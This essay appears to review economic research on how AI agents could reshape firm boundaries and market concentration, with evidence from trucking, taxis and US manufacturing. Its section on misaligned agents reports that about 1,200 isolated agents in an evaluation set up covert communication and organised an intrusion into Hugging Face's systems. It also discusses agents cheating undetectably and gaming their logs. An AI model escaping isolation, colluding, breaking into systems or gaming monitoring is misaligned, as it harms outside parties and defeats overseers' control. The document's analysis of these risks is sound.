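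Columbia Business School observes that General Electric, Johnson & Johnson and Toshiba were splitting up while new internet conglomerates spread across shopping, entertainment and cloud computing. Hoberg and Phillips, in *Scope, Scale, and Concentration*, found that US firms widened their range of activities over 30 years, mainly through acquisitions and research. Their finding fits the prediction that information technology lets firms do a wider range of things, but it predates AI agents and doesn't separate the effect of cheaper coordination from other reasons for buying companies.

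### Better skills and better coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents the newest formal model, which separates two ways agents could improve. Competence is how well an agent does tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well it works with others. Firms in the model hire people, who are scarce, and rent copies of an AI agent, which are not scarce. As a firm grows, its members can specialise more, but they must divide their attention among more colleagues.

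In the main numerical example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers, human or AI, is

1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1

The best firm size is 6 when average coordination is 0.75, about 17 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. Competence doesn't appear in the formula because better skills raise output by the same proportion at every size. Agents that only became better at coding would therefore make firms more productive without increasing the best size. Imas and colleagues expect that firms might shrink at first, as one human manager gets more done with a few agents.

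The formula stops working when coordination reaches 1. Beyond that point, each extra agent adds more to its colleagues' output than it takes from their attention, so a larger firm always produces more per worker. If coordination is 1.1, doubling a very large firm's output raises its costs by about 88% instead of 100%. In a very large market, one AI firm then produces almost everything. In a small market, a giant firm has too few customers to use its advantage fully, so firms of people can survive alongside firms that combine people and AI.

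This result answers part of the objection to the copying argument. Every firm in the model can rent the same agent at the same price, and the market still concentrates because the advantage comes from size. But the result depends on the model's measure of coordination passing 1. Imas and colleagues say that whether it will is an empirical question, and they consider today's agents still fairly poor at coordinating. They describe their results as theoretical scenarios, not forecasts.

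The model is also less informative about vertical integration than about concentration. Its firms sell a finished product and do not buy parts or services from one another, so it does not cover the choice between making an input and buying it. A giant firm could still rent its AI models from one company and reach its customers through another. The model does not show that a giant firm would overcharge either, because it assumes that an outsider could propose to replace the whole industry, which keeps even the largest firm from making a profit.

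### Agents with the wrong goals

The AI safety writer Wei Dai (2019) made an earlier and bolder version of the argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Dai observes that many industries would already favour larger companies if coordination costs did not rise faster than the number of employees. Dai thinks most of these costs arise because people want different things, so a company run by copies of one AGI, all trying to do what the chief executive wants, would avoid them.

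One of the gains Dai describes comes from combining two monopolies at successive stages of production. Suppose customers buy 100 units of a product, less one for each dollar of its price. One company makes the only suitable component for $20, and another turns it into the product at no further cost. If the companies are separate, each adds its own markup, so the component sells for $60 and the product for $80. Customers buy 20 units and the companies earn $1,200 between them. A single owner would pass the component on at its $20 cost and charge $60 for the product. Customers would buy 40 units and the profit would be $1,600, so customers and the owner would both gain. Because this gain comes from removing a monopolist's markup, a merger would achieve little if many specialists competed to supply the component, since its price would already be close to $20.

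Dai's argument also assumes that the agents pursue the chief executive's goals. Hadfield and Koh question this, though they take the argument for large firms seriously. Developers train agents by rewarding some behaviour, but rewards, like contracts, cannot cover every situation. Nobody can be sure what a trained agent is aiming for, because its inner workings are hard to interpret. Agents might also cheat in ways that people cannot detect. A firm that stopped paying supervisors to catch idle employees might have to pay for supervision of its agents instead.

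Agents can coordinate on a large scale without doing the work they were supposed to do, so better coordination doesn't guarantee that their employer benefits. Imas and colleagues report that in cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, came to share false beliefs about how the test was graded, and organised 700 agents to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

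But buyers of outside agents face the same danger and have less access to the agents' records. Misaligned agents limit firm size only if a company finds it harder to supervise its own agents than to check and replace a supplier's.

Patel expects the agency problem at the top of the firm to get worse: it would be harder to ensure that AI managers act in shareholders' interest, because the managers would know almost everything about the company and shareholders would know as little as they do now. Firms also rely on informal understandings to fill gaps in their formal rules. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build agents that learn such norms, since most agents are trained to pursue narrow goals. The published *Comment on "An Economy of AI Agents"* cites a 2012 article by the economists Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson on how these understandings affect what a company can do.

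### Local knowledge and internal competition

The economist Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that no central planner can gather everything people know about their own circumstances. Market prices let people act on that knowledge without anybody collecting it. The objection also applies to a giant firm, which replaces some market prices with its own plans.

Dai distinguishes information that people conceal from information that is hard to move. A customer will not reveal the highest price they would pay, and a supplier will not reveal its lowest cost. Copies of one AGI with the same goals could ask each other, and Dai expects the remaining problem of moving information to be much smaller. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the post with Dai, was less sure. He recalled working in large companies whose plans were too big and complex for an employee to understand, even one who wanted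 the company to succeed.

Patel's idea of merging is the strongest reply to Shah, because a central model could learn what every copy had seen. But merging can only combine information the firm already has, so the firm still wouldn't know whether an outside supplier could have done a job for half the price, or whether customers would have preferred a product it never made. Patel accepts a version of this objection from Gwern, who argues that internal planning can be more efficient than a market in the short run but needs profits and losses as an outside check. Without them, a company can become very good at carrying out a plan that no longer suits its customers.

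Dai, borrowing an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, suggested that a giant firm's divisions could operate almost like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only where coordination was valuable. Shah objected that such divisions would no longer compete with other firms, but guessed that the loss would be small. Dai replied that each division could still keep its own accounts, so the firm could close one that lost money. Shah accepted the point but had imagined each division as the only supplier of its kind, so the firm would have no replacement for a division it closed.

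Dai's reply has another problem. Merging two monopolies produces a gain because the component division passes its product on at cost, but the division then makes no profit however well it is run. If it charged a markup so that its profit reflected its performance, some of the gain would disappear. A large firm can get around this by buying part of what it needs from outsiders and comparing the results, but only if some independent suppliers survive.

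By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting goals hurt companies more than the difficulty of moving information does. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, partly because Hanson had remarked that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Their discussion gives good reason to expect well-aligned agents to let firms grow well beyond their present size, but much less reason to expect a single firm, which was the limit Dai had in mind.

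### Antitrust

Governments can also block mergers that would be efficient. Shah expected existing competition law to prevent companies from gaining too much power. Dai pointed out that US law forbids mergers that substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, and that combining monopolies in different industries may do neither. Shah guessed that courts would apply the spirit of the law, but neither claimed legal expertise.

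The conglomerates that Chen and colleagues model would be hard to judge by market share alone, because a firm can enter many industries without dominating any of them. Hoberg and Phillips found that traditional measures of concentration miss the expansion of US firms into more industries. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers. If a firm grew by copying its own agents, regulators would have no merger to review, although they could still act if it abused a dominant position.

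Dai doubted that such limits would last. A country that put all its productive resources under one AGI might outgrow the others, which would then be under pressure to do the same. Shah replied that less efficient countries do not disappear the way unprofitable companies do, so competition between countries is a weak force unless it becomes military. Dai answered that governments also compete for power and prestige, but acknowledged that theory had misled people on this subject before. Many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and some supported adopting it when the Soviet economy seemed to be catching up.

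## Trucking: one technology that moved firm boundaries both ways

Klein and Wieczorek stress the savings that agents bring between firms, while Hadfield and Koh stress the savings inside them. American trucking had both at once. In the late 1980s, fleets began to install on-board computers. The cheaper kind recorded how a driver had driven. The more expensive kind also let the office locate the truck and send messages to the cab. The economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard used government surveys to work out how each kind affected who owned the trucks.

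### Own truck or hired truck

A company with goods to move, called a shipper, can use its own truck or a for-hire carrier, a trucking firm that hauls other companies' goods. In 1987 about half of American tractor-trailers were in shippers' own fleets. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) explains the choice mainly by who controls the truck's schedule.

Suppose a truck arrives and the load isn't ready. Whether it should wait depends on how urgently the goods need to leave and what else the truck could be doing. A court could not easily verify either. Contracts often include a penalty for delaying a truck, but the amount doesn't vary with the circumstances. The truck's owner therefore has the final say, as in property-rights theory. A shipper can tell its own truck to wait, but it has to bargain with a for-hire carrier. Both then spend effort improving their bargaining positions,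 the shipper by lining up other carriers and the carrier by lining up other loads.

For-hire carriers are better than shippers at keeping trucks full. Few shippers have goods to send in both directions, so somebody has to find a load for the return trip, which truckers call the backhaul. A carrier that deals with many shippers knows who has freight in a distant city. A shipper can ask a broker to find return loads for its own trucks, but the broker has less reason than a carrier to look hard, because it doesn't own the truck and keeps less of the gain.

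The driver's job matters too. Some drivers also unload, sort and store the cargo, and may handle up to 40,000 pounds a day. This service is useful for groceries and for chemicals, which only certified people may handle, but not for gravel, which the driver just dumps. It also makes return loads harder to arrange because the delivery time is less certain. Fleet managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict it to within half an hour if the driver did none of this work, but only to within two or three hours if the driver did a lot of it.

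In Baker and Hubbard's model, for a given amount of service work *s*, hiring a carrier is better when

g − u·s > h

The value of a unit of effort spent looking for return loads is *g* when the driver only drives, and each unit of service reduces that value by *u*. The value of a unit of effort spent looking for rival loads is *h*. A high *h* counts against the carrier because it gives the carrier more reason to waste effort strengthening its bargaining position.

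Suppose *g* is 10, *u* is 2 and *h* is 6. With one unit of service the left side is 8, so the shipper should hire a carrier. With three units it falls to 4, so the shipper should use its own truck. If a new device then raises *g* to 14, the left side returns to 8 and hiring is better again.

### Two kinds of computer

A trip recorder logged when the engine ran, how fast the truck went, how sharply it sped up or slowed down, and how long it spent at each stop. Drivers handed over the data on a floppy disk or cartridge when they got back, so the recorder did not help decide where to send a truck next. But it made service work easier to supervise. Without a recorder, a driver could take too long over the cargo and speed to the next stop, and the fleet's managers would know only that the truck had arrived on time. In the formula, a recorder makes it worthwhile to raise *s*, which favours the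 shipper's own fleet.

Electronic vehicle management systems (tracking systems) record the same things and also report the truck's location, often by satellite. They let dispatchers, who assign trucks to loads, send text messages to drivers. Without them, a driver more than about 25 miles away was out of radio range and had to stop and telephone every three or four hours. With a tracking system, a dispatcher could see when a truck would be free, or send a half-full one to pick up another load. This better coordination raises *g* and favours for-hire carriers. Because tracking systems also monitor drivers, Baker and Hubbard predicted only that they would shift trucking towards shippers' own fleets less than recorders did, and might shift it towards for-hire carriers.

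The gain from better matching was large. *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard 2003) estimated that by 1997 advanced on-board computers had raised capacity use by 13% among the trucks that had them, and by 3% across the industry. Chicago Booth's *The Wireless Revolution* compared the 13% gain to an extra 200-mile haul per truck each week, and reported little evidence that closer supervision of drivers explained it. Hubbard found no such gain in 1992, when many fleets already had the equipment, which suggests that they took years to learn to use it.

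### What happened to shippers' fleets

Baker and Hubbard used the US Census Bureau's truck surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997, which covered about 72,000 tractor-trailers. The surveys did not follow the same trucks over time, so Baker and Hubbard grouped similar trucks by home state, cargo, trailer type and distance. One group was trucks from New Jersey that carried chemicals long distances in tankers. They compared changes in ownership between groups that adopted different equipment.

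Almost no trucks had on-board computers in 1987, but 19% did by 1992 and 34% by 1997. Nearly half of the early devices were trip recorders, while all the net growth after 1992 came from tracking systems. The share of trucks in shippers' own fleets rose from 50.1% to 54.6% by 1992 and fell back to 51.7% by 1997. Trucking deregulation, by comparison, had moved the share by at most about two percentage points.

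The table shows the average share of trucks in shippers' own fleets. Baker and Hubbard sorted the groups separately for each period, so the figures for 1992 differ between the columns.

| Equipment adopted in the period | 1987 to 1992 | 1992 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 54% to 54% | 57% to 55% |
| Mostly trip recorders | 50% to 54% | 50% to 54% |
| Mostly tracking systems | 33% to 32% | 42% to 39% |

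With controls for trailer type and local demand, shippers' share rose by about 2 points more in groups where the use of recorders rose by 20 points more than in others. Switching 20% of trucks from recorders to tracking systems raised for-hire carriers' share by about 3 points. Switching 20% of trucks straight from no computer to tracking systems therefore raised their share by only about 1 point, because one of the systems' two functions favoured shippers and the other favoured for-hire carriers.

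But fleets did not adopt computers at random. If some shippers' business became more regular, they might have bought more trucks and also found recorders more useful, even if recorders had no effect on ownership. Comparing changes within each group removes differences that stay the same over time, but not those that change along with adoption. Baker and Hubbard therefore looked for things that affected adoption but had no direct effect on who owned the trucks. One was how much a group of trucks drove outside its home state, because states tax fuel according to the miles driven in them and the computers make mileage records easier to keep. Others were the region and the number of weeks a year that trucks in the state were in use.

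With this method, tracking systems still moved work to for-hire carriers. But none of these factors affected the adoption of recorders alone, so the separate estimate for recorders was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

The better evidence on recorders comes from comparing types of cargo. If recorders affect ownership by making service work easier to supervise, they should have no effect where drivers do no service work. Baker and Hubbard found no link between recorders and ownership for bulky goods and raw materials, but a clear one for food and mixed cargo. They also found a link for petroleum and chemicals between 1992 and 1997. Any other explanation would have to explain why ownership shifted only where drivers' service work was useful.

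Baker and Hubbard are less sure how much the computers mattered overall. In their simpler estimates, on-board computers account for about 1 point of the 2.9-point fall in shippers' share after 1992. The estimates that correct for who adopted the computers imply that without them the share would have kept rising, to almost 60%. They put little weight on either figure.

### Drivers who owned their trucks

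Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, studied another boundary, between a trucking fleet and a driver who owns the truck. The share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992. On trips of more than 200 miles, the share fell from 21.1% to 13.9%.

Drivers who own their trucks have good reason to look after them. An employee may prefer to drive fast and then take a long break, which gets the load there on time but wears out the truck. However, an owner can refuse a return load and drive away, while an employee who quits far from home has to find another way back. The owner's right to refuse loads, which the industry calls "no forced dispatch", makes planning harder because dispatchers cannot count on the truck and the driver may spend time looking for better offers.

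A recorder lets the fleet see how the truck was driven, which weakens the case for having the driver own it, but it doesn't reduce the bargaining over return loads. Baker and Hubbard therefore expected fewer drivers to own their trucks, especially on long hauls, where a driver has more time to make up for a break. In their main estimates, a 20-point rise in computer use went with an 8% fall in the share of drivers who owned their trucks, and a 15% fall on long hauls. They attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline in driver ownership from 1987 to 1992 to on-board computers.

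They also compared fuel economy to see whether the recorders changed how people drove. Long-haul trucks with recorders got more miles to the gallon, and the advantage was about 0.16 miles per gallon larger for employee drivers than for drivers who owned their trucks. That difference is about as much as a fuel-saving hood adds, and one would expect it if employees had more bad habits for a recorder to correct. Few owners had recorders, so the comparison is imprecise.

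The ownership results also have weaknesses. The estimates for short hauls had the opposite sign, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to grouping together trucks that did different work. Many groups had no owner-drivers in either year, and a simple model that included them showed almost no effect. Baker and Hubbard reply that the share of owner-drivers in these groups could not fall below zero, so the groups cannot show any advantage that the computers gave employers.

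### Monitoring and coordination

Baker and Hubbard conclude that better monitoring led to larger, more integrated firms in trucking, while better coordination led to smaller, less integrated ones. They contrast this with the historian Alfred Chandler's view that technologies such as the telegraph made the giant nineteenth-century companies possible. In their explanation, better matching helps markets more because markets, as Hayek argued, are good at using information that many people hold, and better supervision helps firms more because firms are good at motivating someone whose job has several parts.

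Their second study found that tracking systems did not lead more drivers to own their trucks, and in one set of estimates the systems' extra features were associated with more company drivers. Shippers owned fewer trucks, but the work went to carriers whose advantage was in dealing with many shippers. Better coordination can therefore reduce vertical integration and still favour large firms that match buyers with sellers, which in an agent economy would be orchestrators.

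### Applying the distinction to agents

Agent registries and protocols such as A2A help a buyer find a specialist and follow the work, much like the location and messaging features of a tracking system. If the trucking pattern holds, these registries and protocols should encourage companies to buy from outside specialists.

Activity logs and automated evaluation are more like trip recorders, but their effect depends on who can use them. Suppose a job costs a company 100 to do in-house plus 20 to supervise. An outside specialist charges 90, and the company would spend 5 on finding and contracting with the specialist and 20 on checking the work. Buying costs 115 in total and doing the job in-house costs 120, so the company buys. If a new evaluation tool halves the cost of supervision but needs a full log that only the agent's owner has, the in-house cost falls to 110 and the company does the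 job itself. If the tool also works on the specialist's output, the cost of buying falls to 105 and the company keeps buying.

A company that runs its own agents can usually log everything they do, but A2A lets an outside agent keep its memory and tools private. Better evaluation will therefore tend to favour in-house agents, unless suppliers share logs that buyers can check or buyers can test the finished work without logs. Hydari and Muzaffar raised the possibility that an orchestrator could hold the logs instead. The orchestrator would then gain the most.

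Monitoring can favour ownership even when both sides have it, as trip recorders did in trucking. By 1992, for-hire carriers had recorders in 6.5% of their trucks, and shippers' private fleets had them in 8.8%. Shippers gained more because recorders made it easier to give one driver several kinds of work. Likewise, a company that can follow an agent's every step may trust it to answer a complaint, check the stock and issue a refund. That mix of tasks is awkward to buy from outside because each one has to match the company's own records.

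### Where the comparison breaks down

Baker and Hubbard call it "an open question" whether their results apply outside trucking, and evidence from taxis is a reason for caution. Rawley and Simcoe (2012), in *Information Technology, Productivity, and Asset Ownership*, studied 244 American taxi firms between 1992 and 1997, when many began to use computers to match cabs with passengers. This was a coordination technology, so the trucking result suggests that firms would own fewer of their cabs after adopting it. Ownership fell in both groups, from 86% to 69% of cabs at firms that adopted the computers and from 91% to 62% at the others. The adopters therefore ended up owning about 12 points more than if they had followed the other firms' trend. When Rawley and Simcoe corrected for differences between adopters and other firms, the estimated effect was more than three times as large, but much less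 precise.

The proposed explanation is that computerized dispatching helps newcomers much more than experienced drivers. An experienced driver already knows where to find passengers and is busy most of the time, so better dispatching adds little. A firm with a good dispatching system therefore earns more by buying cabs and renting them to newcomers than by selling its referrals to experienced drivers who own their cabs.

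An orchestrator could face a similar choice. Its referrals are worth much more to an unknown generic agent than to a specialist with loyal clients. If the orchestrator can run a generic agent itself, it may earn more that way than by sending customers to specialists. Better coordination would then lead to more integration, as it did in taxis.

But trucks and taxis have limited capacity, which is much less of a problem for software. A truck that returns empty wastes fuel and a driver's time, so much of the value of tracking systems came from filling it. An idle agent costs almost nothing, and a popular one can serve thousands of clients at once. Coordinating agents is therefore less useful for keeping them busy and more useful for finding the right one. A specialist that already has plenty of clients could still benefit from an orchestrator's referrals, because it could take on more. This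 weakens the reason for integration in Rawley and Simcoe's model.

Owning an agent is also less clear-cut than owning a truck. A company can rent a model from one firm, run it on another firm's computers and keep the instructions, data and logs itself. Better monitoring might therefore lead the company to run its own agents but not to own the model.

Monitoring can also push bad behaviour into whatever the device does not record. The US government later required many truckers to use electronic devices that log their working hours. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that compliance with the limits on hours improved greatly, but the rule may have increased crashes because drivers sped to cover more miles in the time allowed. Agents trained or selected for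 how their logs look could also shift bad behaviour to what the logs miss, which would reduce the savings from supervising them in-house.

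## US manufacturing after the internet

The commercial internet offers a broader test than trucking or taxis, which are single industries where the new equipment in vehicles did more than one job. It spread through American manufacturing from about 1995 and made it much cheaper for factories to exchange information with other companies. Forman and McElheran (2025), in *Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age*, studied more than 5,600 factories in US Census Bureau records from 1992 and 2002. Factories that used the internet to work with customers and suppliers sent a smaller share of their output to other plants of the same company. The shift was modest and happened mainly in factories that already sold to outside customers too.

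### What the census recorded

Forman and McElheran measured vertical integration with Census Bureau data on the share of each plant's annual shipments, by value, that goes to other plants of the same company for further processing. Most studies look at ownership instead, so they count a company with a steel mill and a car factory as integrated even if the mill never supplies the factory. An earlier draft of the study, *Firm Organization in the Digital Age* (Forman and McElheran, 2018), reports that 14% of the value produced by the plants studied stayed in-house in 1992 and 12% in 2002.

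In 1999 the Bureau also asked plants how they used computer networks, including whether they shared each of seven kinds of information, such as order status, production schedules and demand forecasts, with customers, suppliers or other units of their own company. Forman and McElheran counted the kinds that a plant shared with customers and the kinds it shared with suppliers, for a maximum of fourteen, and scaled the total into an index of external use. They built a second index for sharing inside the company and a third for production jobs such as scheduling and product testing. This let them separate the cost of organizing work inside a firm from the cost of using the market, the two costs that Coase distinguished in his footnote on the telephone. Baker and Hubbard had done the same with two kinds of on-board computer.

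A plant scored on the first two indexes only if it used the internet. Many plants already had electronic data interchange (EDI), an older way of exchanging orders and invoices over private networks. Forman and McElheran explain in their online appendix that EDI often required heavy investment in a link to one partner, and that a powerful customer could dictate the standard. EDI could therefore make communication cheaper but increase asset specificity.

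### A small move towards outside buyers

Forman and McElheran compared each plant with itself ten years earlier. By their main estimate, a plant that shared all fourteen kinds of information with outsiders reduced its in-house share by 6 percentage points relative to a plant that shared none. Most plants differed by less than that in how much they shared. In the 2018 draft, they estimate that one standard deviation more external use, a typical difference, was associated with an in-house share about 8% lower, or about one percentage point for a plant that started at 14%.

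Sharing information inside the company was associated with a 1.7-point increase in the in-house share, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Using networks to run production was associated with a fall of about 2 points. On this evidence, easier communication within the firm did not bring more work back in-house. One possible reason is that large companies already had private networks and managers connecting their plants, so the internet added less there. This explanation can't be confirmed from the data, partly because plants that shared a lot with outsiders usually shared a lot internally too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

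The value of in-house shipments also fell, so the drop in the in-house share did not come only from plants winning new outside customers while supplying their sister plants as before. The estimate stayed at about 6 points when Forman and McElheran accounted for plants that had changed owners, so the buying and selling of factories does not explain the result either. Companies mostly kept their plants and let them sell more to outside customers.

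### Did the internet cause it?

If the plants that later used the internet had been turning to outside buyers anyway, their in-house shares should have started falling before 1995. Forman and McElheran checked this with yearly data and found no significant difference in 1993 and 1994, and a fall of 3.8 points afterwards. This supports their interpretation, but not conclusively. The survey took place only once, so they had to assume that every plant that used the internet in 1999 had started in 1995. The contrast between the early and later years also weakened when they allowed each industry its own trend.

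Cause and effect could also run the other way. Suppose a sister plant closes, and the plant that supplied it has to find new customers. It sets up internet links to deal with them, and the records then show external internet use alongside a falling in-house share. To deal with this, Forman and McElheran used the method that Baker and Hubbard had applied to trucks, with factors, called instruments, that should affect only adoption. Forman and McElheran (2013), in *The Digital Reorganization of Firm Boundaries*, a still earlier draft, give the fullest account of the three they chose:

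- The first is the local cost of providing telephone and data lines, which engineers estimated from the terrain and the number of subscribers. Where lines cost more, plants adopted less.
- The second is the share of the company's other plants that used computer-aided design. A company with that experience finds it easier to introduce other software.
- The third is internet use by competitors in the other places where the company has plants. Those rivals push the company's plants there to adopt, which makes adoption cheaper for the rest of the company.

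None of these depends on whether a particular plant has just lost its in-house customer, so the instruments deal well with reverse causation. Using all three together raised the estimated fall in the in-house share from 6 points to 33, which can't be the average effect because the average plant had only 14 points to lose. Using telecommunications costs alone gave an estimate of 112 points, which is impossible for a share and reflects how weakly those costs predicted adoption. Forman and McElheran suggested in 2013 that the instruments might pick out the plants that respond most strongly. The simple comparison of 6 points is a better guide to the size of the effect, and the instrumented estimates are mainly evidence about its direction.

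The three instruments leave other explanations open. A company that invested in computer-aided design may have been reorganising in general, and design files are also easy to send to an outside buyer. Competitors may have adopted the internet because their whole industry was moving towards outsourcing. Places with cheap telephone lines tend to be densely populated, so outside customers there may have multiplied for other reasons during the 1990s. Forman and McElheran tested whether the instruments contradicted one another and found that they did not, but this kind of test can't detect a bias that all three share.

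### Which plants changed

The result applies to plants that already supplied both sister plants and outside customers, which Forman and McElheran call plural selling. Their main sample excluded plants that had previously sent nothing or almost everything in-house. Without those exclusions, the effect across about 20,000 plants in 2002 was close to zero, though it was about 7 points among plants that had sold both ways. They also found no effect on the average company when they grouped the plants into some 2,200 companies. These wider comparisons are weaker because they compare different plants in a single year, but they limit how far the main result can be generalized.

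The limit makes sense. Some plants can't easily supply sister plants, for example because they make glass in a continuous process, so they have no in-house shipments to divert. Others work only for their own company, perhaps to keep a design secret. A plural seller already has salespeople, prices and a reputation with outside customers, so it can easily switch its next order between sister plants and outside customers. Plants with no spare capacity were also among those that changed most, according to a Cornell press release (Mangus-Sharpe 2024, in *Research*). A full factory can accept a new outside order only by turning down another customer, which may be a sister plant.

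The 2013 draft covers only about 2,500 plants and stops in 1999, so its figures are less reliable. In-house shares fell significantly only at plants that exchanged information online with both suppliers and customers. They fell by 11.5 points in transport equipment, which has long and complicated supply chains, and by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points in the rest of manufacturing. They fell by 4.7 points at plants without electronic data interchange (EDI) and did not fall at plants with it. Forman and McElheran suggest that a proprietary link to existing customers makes it more expensive to add new ones, but they also note that EDI users may have adjusted before the study began.

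The EDI result matters for agents because a company can connect to a partner's agent through an open protocol such as A2A or through a private connection built for one large customer. If the pattern from the 1990s holds, companies that have already built private connections would switch suppliers less readily when an open protocol arrives.

Forman and McElheran could study only plants that existed in both 1992 and 2002, so their evidence leaves out new companies. This gap matters more for agents than for factories, because new companies would supply many of the specialists in a fragmented agent economy. In the 2013 draft, they guess, without data, that start-ups would show less of the effect because they are small and make fewer products. Forman told Mangus-Sharpe that AI investment is very likely changing companies' organisation too, but did not predict in which direction.

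### Why companies own plants that don't supply them

An in-house share of 14% is surprisingly low for companies that own successive stages of production. In *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2012) looked at this more closely. They used surveys from 1993 and 1997 that sampled about 6.3 million individual shipments from plants whose owner also had a business in an industry that used the product. They counted a shipment as in-house if the owner had such a business in the postal area where it was going.

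Almost half of the plants made no in-house shipments. At the median plant, in-house shipments were less than 0.1% of the total value shipped. Across all the plants, they were 16% of the total value, because the few plants that shipped a lot in-house tended to be large. About 1% of plants supplied only their own company.

The low shares could be misleading, because a plant may make far more than its owner's other plants need. In an example from Atalay and colleagues, a company's copper mill makes $100 million of metal a year, but its pipe factory needs only $10 million. The mill's in-house share is 10%, although the factory gets all its copper from the mill. They therefore measured in-house shipments against what the company's later stages needed, for the companies where they had enough data. About 44% still shipped nothing in-house. They also tried counting a shipment as in-house if it went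 to any county where the owner had a suitable business. This must overstate the true figure, but the median share rose only to 7%.

Atalay and colleagues conclude that companies own successive stages of production mainly to share intangible inputs, such as management, marketing knowledge and research. These are hard to buy and sell, because a buyer can't judge know-how before seeing it and needn't pay for it afterwards. After a takeover, plants began to ship to places where their new owner already sold goods, and to make products that the owner already made. This fits the idea that the owner passes on its customers and methods, but the researchers could not observe the know-how itself and call the evidence suggestive. They also found that plants in vertically integrated companies were more productive mainly because they had been better to begin with.

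This finding helps explain why the internet could change where goods went without making companies sell their factories. It also helps show which parts of the agent economy a protocol could separate. MCP and A2A carry requests, results and messages, but not a research team's experience or the habits that make a group of developers good at building agents. A model maker that owns an agent business may therefore keep it even if the business's customers use other companies' models, just as a manufacturer keeps a mill that mostly supplies outside customers.

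### The older prediction

Forman and McElheran were testing a 1987 prediction by Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin that computers would reduce the cost of using markets by more than the cost of coordinating inside firms, making firms smaller and less integrated. In the earlier example, finding, contracting with and checking a specialist cost 30, while directing the company's own staff cost only 5. If computers halve both costs, buying becomes 15 cheaper and making only 2.5 cheaper, so the company switches to the specialist. The manufacturing results are in the predicted direction, but the argument leaves out the cost of the work itself, which agents may also reduce.

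Lorin Hitt's 1999 study was one of the first to test the prediction on many companies across many industries. It found that companies that spent more on information technology tended to be less integrated. Forman and McElheran point out that studies of this kind inferred integration from ownership, by checking whether a company's units belonged to industries that normally supply one another. By that measure, half of the plants that Atalay and colleagues studied would count as integrated even though they shipped nothing to other parts of their own company. Total spending on technology also combines systems for dealing with outsiders and systems for managing employees. Hitt's result agrees with the later one, but it can't show which use of computers was responsible.

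*Technology and Production Fragmentation*, by the economist Teresa Fort, found that American firms that adopted electronic networks were more likely to pay other companies to do part of their manufacturing. The link was stronger in industries where a firm can put its specifications into an electronic file, and the technology encouraged buying from American suppliers more than from foreign ones. Language models can work from looser instructions than machine tools can, so agents may widen the range of work that a company can specify well enough to send out, though this would not make the results easier to check.

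### Fewer sellers at the same time

Over the same decades, a growing share of sales went to the largest firms. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measured concentration in hundreds of narrowly defined US industries between 1982 and 2012. In manufacturing, the four largest firms in an industry had on average 43% of its sales, and their share grew by about one point every five years. In retail, the average was 22%, but it grew by more than two points every five years. The share of American employees who worked for firms with more than 5,000 people rose from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016, so the economy did not move towards smaller firms, contrary to what the 1987 prediction suggested.

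Lower costs of trading between companies can reduce vertical integration while increasing concentration. Suppose ten appliance makers each produce their own switches, nine at a cost of $10 per switch and the tenth at $8. Buying from another company adds $3 per switch for finding the supplier, ordering and checking, so an outside switch would cost at least $11 and every company makes its own. If the internet cuts the $3 to $1, the tenth company can sell to the others at any price between $8 and $9, and all of them gain. Nine companies are then less vertically integrated, and one company makes all the switches.

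Autor and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for consumer markets. When buyers can compare prices online, more of them find the most productive firm, and it grows at its rivals' expense. Software also has a large fixed cost that a big firm can spread over more sales. Their example is Walmart, whose systems for tracking deliveries and stock would arguably have been too expensive for a smaller retailer. Autor and colleagues doubt that weaker enforcement of competition law is the main cause of rising concentration, because concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators were stricter, and because productivity grew faster in the industries that were concentrating. None of this measures how much of the rise in concentration was due to the internet. Their figures also leave out imports, so a manufacturer's customers may have had more suppliers to choose from than the figures suggest.

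Large firms came to lead fewer industries on average. In 1982, a firm among the top four in one industry was also among the top four in an average of 0.37 others, and by 2012 the figure had fallen to 0.24. This decline is compatible with Hoberg and Phillips's finding that US firms had widened their range of activities, because a firm can enter several new lines of business without becoming one of the four largest sellers in any of them.

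The internet can't be the whole explanation for rising concentration in US manufacturing, where concentration rose faster before the 1970s than after. The hundred largest manufacturers held about 20% of the sector's assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s, two decades before factories went online. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics going back to 1918 to trace the trend across the economy. The share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1% of American corporations has risen from 70% in the early 1930s to 97%. In services, retail and wholesale trade, concentration rose faster after the 1970s, which better fits an explanation based on computers.

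In a 2021 draft of the same study, *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann reported that the timing and size of the rise in an industry's concentration closely matched how heavily it invested in research and information technology. That is consistent with the fixed-cost argument, since research and software cost the same however many units a firm sells. It would also suggest that agents could concentrate an industry even without changing coordination between firms. In the published version, they leave the cause open but say that any explanation should account for the rise over the whole century and for the difference in timing between industries.

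Kwon and colleagues also warn against treating concentration as a measure of market power, because it can rise whether competition gets tougher or weaker. In the switch example, the only remaining supplier can't charge more than $9, since above that price its customers would go back to making their own switches. But once they have scrapped their machines and lost the people who ran them, the supplier can charge up to what it would cost them to start again.

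## The computer industry after standard interfaces

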